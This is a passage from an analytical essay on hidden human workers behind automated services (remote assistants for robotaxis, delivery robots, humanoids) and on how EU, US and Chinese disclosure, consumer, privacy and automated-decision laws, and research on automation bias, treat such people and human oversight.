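Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The mistake could have happened without either problem, because a licensed driver looking at a current picture can also misjudge it. We also can't tell from one incident how often assistants are wrong. Calculating that would require the number of requests they answer, which Waymo won't disclose.

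### What has happened since

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate the use of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also promised a bill that would set standards for where they work, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to the cars, and would require companies to report on them. He does not seem to have introduced the bill by early December 2026.

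The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in January, would make companies report miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stoppages. These figures would be useful, but they might not include cases where a remote helper got a car moving before it counted as stopped. In June, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA again, this time about Tesla's driver-assistance system, and complained that companies have to report little safety data.

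NHTSA has focused on how the cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that it was planning standards for what driverless cars must be able to do, with tests to measure their performance, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison also told companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. Such tests could show whether a car handles a situation well, but they would not show how much it depends on people unless they excluded or recorded remote help.

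Other lawmakers have also been mainly concerned with driverless cars blocking emergency crews. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a House bill that would set national standards to prevent this. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced licensing and required emergency plans.

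California already has training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox says it follows. A bill that came before a state senate committee in April would add requirements for remote assistants and local technicians, with civil penalties for violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). But federal law could override such rules. Smart Cities Dive describes a draft House bill that would stop states from regulating driverless vehicles whose makers have filed a safety case with NHTSA, possibly with an exception for vehicles already in use.

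### Delivery robots and the 99.2%

Publishing a rate doesn't help much if readers can't tell what it measures. In December 2026 Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, announced that its robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. The headline of Lee (2026), *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, presented this as a share of journeys, which is a very different claim. There seems to be no published study behind the figure.

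If a typical delivery is 2 kilometres long, the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of a five-lane road. The company could report 99.2% even if a person steered every robot across one such road on every trip, so that no journey was completed without help. It could also report 99.2% if a person drove one trip in every 125 from start to finish and none of the others. The share of journeys completed without help could therefore be anything from 0% to 99.2%.

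The number of interventions is just as uncertain. The robots travel about 7,000 kilometres a month, and 0.8% of that is 56 kilometres. That distance could be made up of 3,500 interventions of 16 metres each, or about eight for every hour the service operates, but it could also be only 560 interventions of 100 metres each. Help given while a robot is stopped, such as permission to cross a road, might add nothing to the distance.

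According to a headline in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), remote staff steer the Seoul robot through every crosswalk. The article supports this claim only with general remarks about delivery robots. The 99.2% figure is compatible with the claim but doesn't confirm it.

Woowa also said that remote interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. Without the initial level, we can't tell whether staff now step in once per delivery or once in a hundred. Part of the drop may come from a change in the operators' job. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that one operator at first had to keep watching two or three robots on a screen, but now handles more than 20. Lee reports that the system assigns operators a task only when a robot needs intervention. People who no longer watch every robot will probably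 step in less often even if the robots haven't improved, though Woowa says it has also moved decisions from people to software.

A count of remote interventions can also miss other kinds of help. Rojas mentions research on online videos of delivery robots in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. A company can report an accurate rate while people it doesn't count do the work, as with Presto's 95% figure, which left out the remote workers who entered orders.

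### People behind humanoid robots

Humanoid robots make it harder to guess what a person is controlling, because software may move the legs while an operator moves the hands or supplies the voice. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that people had controlled some of this remotely. Robert Scoble, a technology commentator who was there, said an engineer had told him that software controlled the walking.

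The robots' conversation was unusually quick and natural for the time, which was a good cue to guests that a human was involved. One guest asked and was told, through the robot, that a human was assisting it. This was good evidence, since a company showing off its robots has little reason to claim human help falsely. But someone watching a short clip of a robot pouring a drink would not have had that answer.

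1X was more open about its home robot, NEO, when it began taking orders in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot and found that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling everything she saw it do, including fetching water and loading a dishwasher. 1X planned to sell NEO with a mode in which a remote operator would perform tasks the software couldn't, and to use recordings of these sessions for training. Owners would schedule the sessions and could mark areas of the home as off limits.

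An owner who has approved a session doesn't have to infer from the robot's movements that an operator is connected, but still has to trust that operators connect only when allowed. The company also needs to be clear about who can see the recordings later, since a robot folding laundry by itself may still be collecting video for a reviewer.

Viewers can also suspect that a human is involved when none is. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so smoothly that many viewers thought it was a person in a costume. The company responded by cutting open the covering on one of the robot's legs in front of an audience to show the machinery underneath.

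The cut was excellent evidence that nobody was inside the robot, and the same test would have exposed the Mechanical Turk at once. But it did nothing to rule out an operator elsewhere, because a remotely controlled robot has the same machinery in its leg. To test for a remote operator, Xpeng would have had to disconnect the robot's communications and give it a task that could not have been rehearsed.

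## Disclosure rules and the hidden person

Users can rarely verify whether a person is behind a product, so they depend heavily on what companies are required to tell them. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have passed disclosure rules since 2018. Nearly all of these rules deal with machines that people might mistake for a person, and hardly any cover the reverse.

### The European rule

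Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that users learn they are interacting with AI. The rule has exceptions for some law-enforcement systems and for cases where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article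 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably follow them. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. Companion apps and systems that give financial advice or handle complaints will likely need to remind users repeatedly.

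The guidelines on Article 50(1) discuss human workers mainly to settle when a company doesn't have to tell customers they are dealing with AI. If a customer-service worker uses AI to help write replies, the customer is dealing with the worker and the duty doesn't apply. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the company must disclose which are AI-generated, unless people are the customer's main contacts and have "properly reviewed and sent" them. A company isn't exempt just because a person could step in. But Article 50(1) doesn't require it to mention a live operator, a standby helper or a reviewer.

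The dating apps that Anthropic described, where workers tapped replies suggested by a model, show how hard this line is to draw. Any reply that the software sent by itself would clearly need a label in Europe. The studio could argue that a person had reviewed and sent the others. The guidelines don't define proper review for chats. For published articles, which fall under a different duty, the European Commission requires someone to examine the substance, and a spelling check doesn't count. By that standard, a quick tap on a ready-made reply probably wouldn't be enough.

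The guidelines come closest to revealing a person when they require AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that phones a restaurant would have to name the diner or the company behind the call. The restaurant would then know who is responsible for the booking, but not whether a call-centre worker has taken over the conversation, as happened with Google Duplex.

### When is a machine obvious?

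The "obvious" exception depends on users being able to recognise a machine without being told. Judges in the Finnish conversation test couldn't do so reliably, even though they were looking for one. The European Commission accepts that this is becoming harder and wants to limit the exception to cases where the average member of the likely audience has "almost no doubt left". It would allow the exception for a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but not for a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a person's.

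Companies can consider writing style, tone of voice and profile pictures when they decide whether it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI. In the Finnish test, writing style misled judges more often than it helped them, so a company may be wrong to assume that customers will recognize its chatbot by its stiff prose.

Most commercial chatbots don't try to pass as human, so they should be easier to recognise than the machines in these tests. But about a tenth of participants in *A Cracked Mirror* were wrong or unsure even after the researchers told them their partner was an AI. A company will therefore struggle to show that the general public, without being told, has almost no doubt that its chatbot is an AI. A survey wouldn't settle the matter, because European courts don't define the average consumer statistically, but the company still has to show that the exception applies.

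A person may be working behind a system that is obviously a machine. Presto's drive-thru customers heard a synthetic voice while workers entered their orders. A company with a similar system in Europe might argue that its voice was too obviously artificial to need a label. With or without the label, customers would not learn about the workers, because the label would only disclose that they were talking to AI.

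One of the Commission's examples does deal with whether a person is there. It treats it as obvious that characters in a single-player video game are computer-controlled, partly because the game clearly allows no other person to take part. The game's design is a much better reason than a robotic voice to conclude that nobody is there, because it determines who can take part. It doesn't rule out someone at the company reading the player's conversations later.

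### American state laws

Since July 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person. An account that staff run half the time may therefore not count as a bot, so a company could avoid the law by involving more people, without having to disclose their involvement.

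California's companion-chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it isn't. The operator must always tell users it knows to be children, and remind them at least every three hours. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, but the law doesn't require a staff member to join the conversation.

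New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. This notice comes closer than most to a promise that no human is present. It would be false if a staff member had taken over the chat, and the law does not address that situation.

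Utah has required disclosure of generative AI in consumer transactions since 2024. Under amendments from 2025, a business must disclose it when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk exchanges. The duty to answer applies only if the business is using AI, so a worker posing as a chatbot does not have to reveal that they are human under this rule.

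### China and the missing takeover

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. Providers must tell users they are dealing with AI, not a real person. Fines for serious violations start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

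The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) contains an earlier version that would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and to cover these takeovers in its safety assessments.

The final rules keep the duty to contact someone but no longer require a person to take over. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation of the rules, shows that providers must intervene with measures such as offering suitable help, but can choose whether to use a person for this.

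Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, had objected that a person suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report his objection in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, though it is unclear whether it influenced the final text. A provider could reduce the shock by warning users in advance that a person might join in an emergency, but the draft didn't require this warning or any announcement at the moment of takeover. It did require a prominent notice that the user was interacting with AI and not a person. That notice would have been false once a person took over, when a suicidal user most needed to know who was there.

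The final rules still require providers to have content-management staff as well as technology, in proportion to the size and type of the service. Some of these staff will presumably read conversations, but the rules don't require providers to tell users this. Providers can't give chats to third parties without the user's explicit consent or a legal basis, which restricts outside contractors more than a provider's own employees. The draft required separate consent before a provider could train its models on any chat data. The final version requires it only for sensitive personal information, so providers can probably have people label more of the other chats for training.

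In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. Xin thinks the American laws leave most choices to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China tries to protect users more actively. Neither approach does much to reveal a hidden person.

Another Chinese proposal does cover people who control artificial figures. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes draft rules on "digital humans", virtual figures that an algorithm or a real person can control. The rules were still a draft in August, when *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (Chen, 2026) highlighted their principle that whoever actually controls the figure is ultimately responsible for it. This could help a fraud victim find someone to hold liable, but viewers can't learn from it alone whether a person is controlling the figure.

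| Rule | In force since | When a company must reveal the machine | Does it cover ordinary customer service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Yes |
| California, bots | July 2019 | To avoid liability for certain deceptive uses | Only for those uses |
| California, companions | January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known children | No |
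| New York, companions | November 2025 | At the start, then every three hours | No |
| Utah, generative AI | May 2024 | When clearly asked, or in some professional services | Yes |
| China, human-like AI | July 2026 | While providing the service | No |

### Other laws that can reach a hidden person

None of the rules in the table requires a company to disclose that a person is behind an AI system. More general laws sometimes do, or at least punish a company for lying about it, but they protect different people.

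The SEC used securities law, which prohibits material false statements to investors, against Presto and the founder of Nate. The law can compensate or protect investors, but a Nate customer whose card details a worker typed into a website has no claim under it as a customer. A company could also comply by telling investors everything about its workers without informing customers.

Consumer-protection law is closer to the user's interests. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. EU law also prohibits misleading people about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission says that a service's use of AI may be an essential characteristic, which the seller must disclose before the customer signs a contract, even if the use of AI is obvious.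 If so, human involvement could also be an essential characteristic when people do much of the work in a supposedly automated service. But a court would ask whether the truth might have changed the customer's decision. Someone buying a burger probably doesn't care who enters the order, but someone choosing an app to confide in may care a great deal.

The FTC has already used this approach in a case about undisclosed human viewing. In 2023 it alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had not properly told customers that people were reviewing recordings to train algorithms, among other purposes. Ring's terms mentioned that it could use recordings to improve its products, but the FTC didn't think that was adequate notice that people would watch them. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds.

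Wiretap law can help someone who was overheard, even if they bought nothing. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it or listens in, and victims can sue for $5,000 per violation. But a company is a party to a chat with its customer, so its employees usually aren't eavesdropping when they read along. Judges disagree about outside suppliers. Some treat a supplier as the company's tool, like a tape recorder. Others ask whether the supplier could use the conversation for its own purposes. A federal judge took that approach in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) and allowed a case about software that processed customer-service calls to continue. It is also harder to sue over someone who reads a stored chat later, because one of California's main provisions covers only messages in transit.

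Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its Siri assistant had recorded private conversations after switching on by accident. The lawsuit followed a 2019 Guardian report that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. The money was for people whose devices might have picked up their private conversations. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement set no legal precedent.

Data-protection law comes closest to requiring companies to reveal the person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company collecting personal data must name the recipients or at least the categories they belong to. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people who ask are entitled to know the actual recipients, unless identifying them is impossible or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. An outside call centre is a recipient,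 but the Court ruled later that year, in a case about a Finnish bank, that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not.

A European customer could therefore find out that a contractor in Manila had received their chat, but perhaps not that someone at the company's head office had read it. The answer might also take a month to arrive, and it might not show whether the contractor read the chat live or afterwards.

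| Law | Whom it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Investors | Gives a customer no remedy as a customer |
| Consumer protection | Customers whose choices a false claim or omission could affect | The hidden person has to matter to the choice |
| Wiretap law | People whose conversations someone recorded or overheard | The company's own staff usually don't count |
| Data protection | People whose personal data a company handles | Employees don't count as recipients |

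### A bot that hands over without notice

Suppose an insurer's chatbot introduces itself as AI and starts helping a customer with a claim for a cancelled holiday. After ten messages, the software gets stuck and passes the chat to a worker at an outside call centre, but the name and icon on the screen stay the same. The customer still thinks that only software is replying, and explains that the holiday was cancelled because of a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

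In Europe, the insurer has probably complied with Article 50(1), since it disclosed the AI at the start and the article doesn't require it to announce the worker. If the chatbot were set to repeat its notice during complaints, the customer might see "You are talking to an AI" while the worker was typing. If the worker had handed the customer to the chatbot instead, the insurer would have had to disclose the AI by the time it took over.

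The GDPR would require the insurer to name the call centre, or the kind of company it is, in a privacy notice. The customer could later ask which company received the chat. Information about someone's mental health also gets extra protection, so the insurer would need a specific legal ground for sharing it. None of this would have warned the customer before they typed the message. If the customer complained that the insurer had misled them, a court might accept that they would have kept the diagnosis to themselves had they known. But consumer law covers decisions to buy, keep or use a service, and it is less clear that sharing the diagnosis was such a decision.

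In California, the companion law wouldn't apply to an insurer's helpdesk. The bot law probably wouldn't either, because the insurer disclosed the bot and wasn't trying to make a sale. The customer might have a wiretap claim if the call centre could use the chats for its own purposes. In Utah, if the customer asked, "Am I talking to a human?" and the worker said no, this would not break the rule on disclosing AI, although it could still count as an ordinary deceptive practice. China's rules exclude customer service of this kind.

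If the same thing happened in a companion app in New York, the operator could follow the wording of the law by displaying a notice that the user was not communicating with a human, even though they were.

In all of these places, the insurer could solve most of the problem by displaying "A member of staff has joined this chat" before the customer mentions the hospital.

### What a fuller disclosure would contain

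A company could answer the user's questions by saying who is writing the replies, who can step in, who may read the conversation later, and how often each happens. The insurer's opening notice might read, "Software writes these replies. Staff can take over, and we will tell you if they do. Staff or contractors may read this chat later." The notice could link to the frequency figures.

An intervention rate should count everyone who can affect the result, including contractors, unlike Presto's 95%, which left out the remote workers. Companies should also state whether the rate refers to conversations, replies or orders. The chance that someone will read a chat later varies too much for an average to be useful. Suppose a company flags 10,000 of a million chats as alarming, and staff read half of those plus one in 10,000 of the rest. They read about 5,100 chats, or one in 196. But the chance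 is one in two for a flagged chat and one in 10,000 for any other, so the company should publish the two rates separately.

Companies may object that these rates are trade secrets. A rival could use them to judge how good the software is, though it could also estimate them by opening a few hundred chats and counting how often staff join. If every company had to disclose the same things, each would learn as much about its rivals as they learned about it. Companies could also give detailed rates to a regulator in confidence, as Markey's critics in the driverless-car industry might prefer. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the bare fact that people are involved. Nate's founder allegedly called the company's automation rate a trade secret when it was close to zero.

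A second problem is that people ignore notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Most skipped its privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" even for its own short AI notices. Users probably wouldn't read a long description of staffing at the top of every chat.

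A notice that appears only when a person joins should work better, because it is short, rare and relevant to what the user types next. The published figures can be useful even if few people read them. If a company states that nobody reads its chats, a single worker can show a journalist or regulator that this is false, and the company then has to answer for its public statement. The SEC could act against Presto over its false claims about human order taking. Presto would have been harder to catch if it had never mentioned the subject.

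Disclosure could also put workers at risk. People who moderate violent content or refuse insurance claims have good reason to hide their names from angry users. But users only need to know the worker's role, and "a member of staff" is enough. Staying hidden also has a downside for workers, since people tend to treat supposed bots worse than people. Some users would probably be more polite if they knew a person was reading their messages.

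The most difficult objection is that disclosure can remove a benefit. Participants in Gratch and colleagues' health interviews were less afraid of being judged when they thought no human was watching. If a clinic told patients that staff might read their answers, some might hide symptoms, and their treatment could suffer. A warning about later review may do less harm than the live observer in that experiment, but any harm would fall on the patients the disclosure is supposed to protect.

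If patients confide only because they wrongly believe that nobody will read their answers, though, the clinic is getting their secrets under false pretences. It could offer an interview that staff can't read, or ask for permission before passing on particular answers. Where safety requires someone to read alarming messages, the clinic could say so and explain what triggers a review. Some patients would still hold back, and a clinic that believes the medical benefit outweighs this would need better evidence than now exists.

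Disclosing that a person is involved might increase trust in some services, since people tend to find the same words more caring when they think a human wrote them. But experiments on labels have mostly compared "human" with "AI". Hardly anyone seems to have tested a label such as "AI, with staff who can step in", so companies can't yet show that such a label would drive users away.

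## Hidden people and human oversight

A label such as "AI, with staff who can step in" discloses that people are involved and implies that they make the product safer. Many laws on automated decisions also rely on people for safety. If software can refuse someone a loan, for example, a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. But many hidden workers have a quite different job, so a user who learns that people are involved still doesn't know whether anyone is supervising the software.

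### Doing, checking and stopping

The term "human in the loop" can truthfully describe someone who does some of a system's work, someone who checks it or someone who can stop it. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. The bank could use the term for any of three people. A clerk types in figures that the software can't read from applicants' payslips. A loan officer compares each recommendation with the application and can change it. A manager can switch the software off if it starts refusing everyone from one part of town.

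Presto's executives used the phrase for the workers who entered drive-thru orders, in messages the SEC later quoted. These workers created the orders themselves rather than checking ones the software had entered. A worker who noticed that the software kept getting "no onions" wrong could enter each order correctly, but presumably couldn't take the system out of service.

Some people can check a system but not stop it. Contractors read ChatGPT conversations only after they take place. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent, and the agents mostly deal with problems the software has already detected.

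Someone who does the work needs the skill and time to do it. Someone who checks the system's answer also needs evidence about the case from another source to compare it with. Someone who can stop the system needs to hear about a fault in time to act, and be free to do so.

### What the law requires of the person

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed standard. Companies must design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a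 machine recommends.

The company that makes the system only has to make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to look at every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

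None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

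An older European rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly, for example by denying them credit. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must let them give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

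The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. European data-protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

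In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having an employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily exempt the lender from Article 22 of the GDPR.

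The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far the decision came from profiling. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

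A hidden worker can change a customer's rights. If an insurer advertises that AI settles its claims but a contractor decides them, the decisions aren't solely automated, and the customer can't use Article 22 of the GDPR to demand human intervention. A customer who believes the advertising will be wrong about both who made the decision and which rules apply.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

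Companies can also claim more human judgement than they provide. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The process had four steps:

1. A patient's doctor sent Cigna a bill, with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checked whether Cigna considered the procedure medically necessary for that diagnosis.
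3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't, one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, signed the denial, usually as part of a batch.

Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors didn't open patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to process 50 claims at a time.

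With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have spent two minutes on at most 1% of the claims, even if they spent no time on the rest.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna's internal targets allowed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, 121,000 claims would take one doctor about four years of full-time work. PxDx claims are simpler, but a 1.2-second review is about 200 times quicker than a four-minute one.

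Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. A Cigna medical director had signed the letter. Cigna's doctors also signed denials in bulk, so the signature was very weak evidence that a doctor had considered the case, though patients could reasonably read it that way. The letter's vague wording made van Terheyden suspicious. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

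Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement days after patients sued, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In a fuller, undated reply, Cigna says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review the others. Cigna adds that patients have already had the treatment by then, and that their doctors can correct a code and resubmit the bill.

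These are reasonable points about how much harm PxDx does, but they don't address what a doctor can review in 1.2 seconds. If comparing two codes is enough to decide a claim, the doctor adds nothing, and Cigna could openly leave the decision to software. If a claim needs medical judgement, the doctor has to look at the patient's records. This problem exists whether or not the software counts as AI, although that classification could determine whether a law on AI applies.

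The patients' lawsuit has gone partly in their favour. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerns insurance plans that required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. The judge found this contrary to the plans' wording, because a medical director who only "pushes the button" leaves the decision to the algorithm. He also thought doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not be overseeing the algorithm. But at that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

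The same ruling shows how hard it is for patients to tell who or what rejected their claims. Six patients blamed Cigna's PxDx algorithm, but the judge found that it had not reviewed the claims of three of them. Cigna produced evidence that every PxDx denial came with a separate letter listing the codes, and these three patients had no such letter.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They were due to ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other patients, and both sides would file written arguments on that request until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

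### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Reviewers who are given more time may still miss errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task. All the students had reliable gauges, and some also had an automated aid that alerted them to events needing attention. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who relied on the gauges alone.

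Expertise reduces overreliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they thought was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

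The danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, may grow as machines improve. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to trust the next one, and less practice at spotting a bad one. The AI Act tries to address this by making overseers aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't give a reviewer more time or better information. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on the companies that make AI systems, neglects how design and context cause the bias, and will be hard to enforce.

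But people don't always defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They may still have trusted both too much, but not because the advice came from a machine.

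Evidence from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike a Cigna doctor who doesn't open the file, they had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them.

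### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies expect people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Second, the promise of oversight gives agencies "a false sense of security", so they adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agencies can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

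Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate, and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked, before using the algorithm. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

Newer research supports the first part of the argument in some settings. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024) found that 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, tested on hiring and lending decisions, were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help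 where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

Most of the experiments behind these averages tested people using AI as an adviser, and few gave anyone the power to stop it, so the averages don't show that oversight always fails. The Allegheny workers did catch some errors, which may mean that reviewers need independent information and that agencies need to test whether reviewers use it. Green proposes something similar, and the AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could lead regulators to demand such tests.

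The second part of the argument, that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms, is harder to test because researchers would need to know which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the rules. But the belief that Green worries about does exist. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one specialist complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it.

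### Who takes the blame

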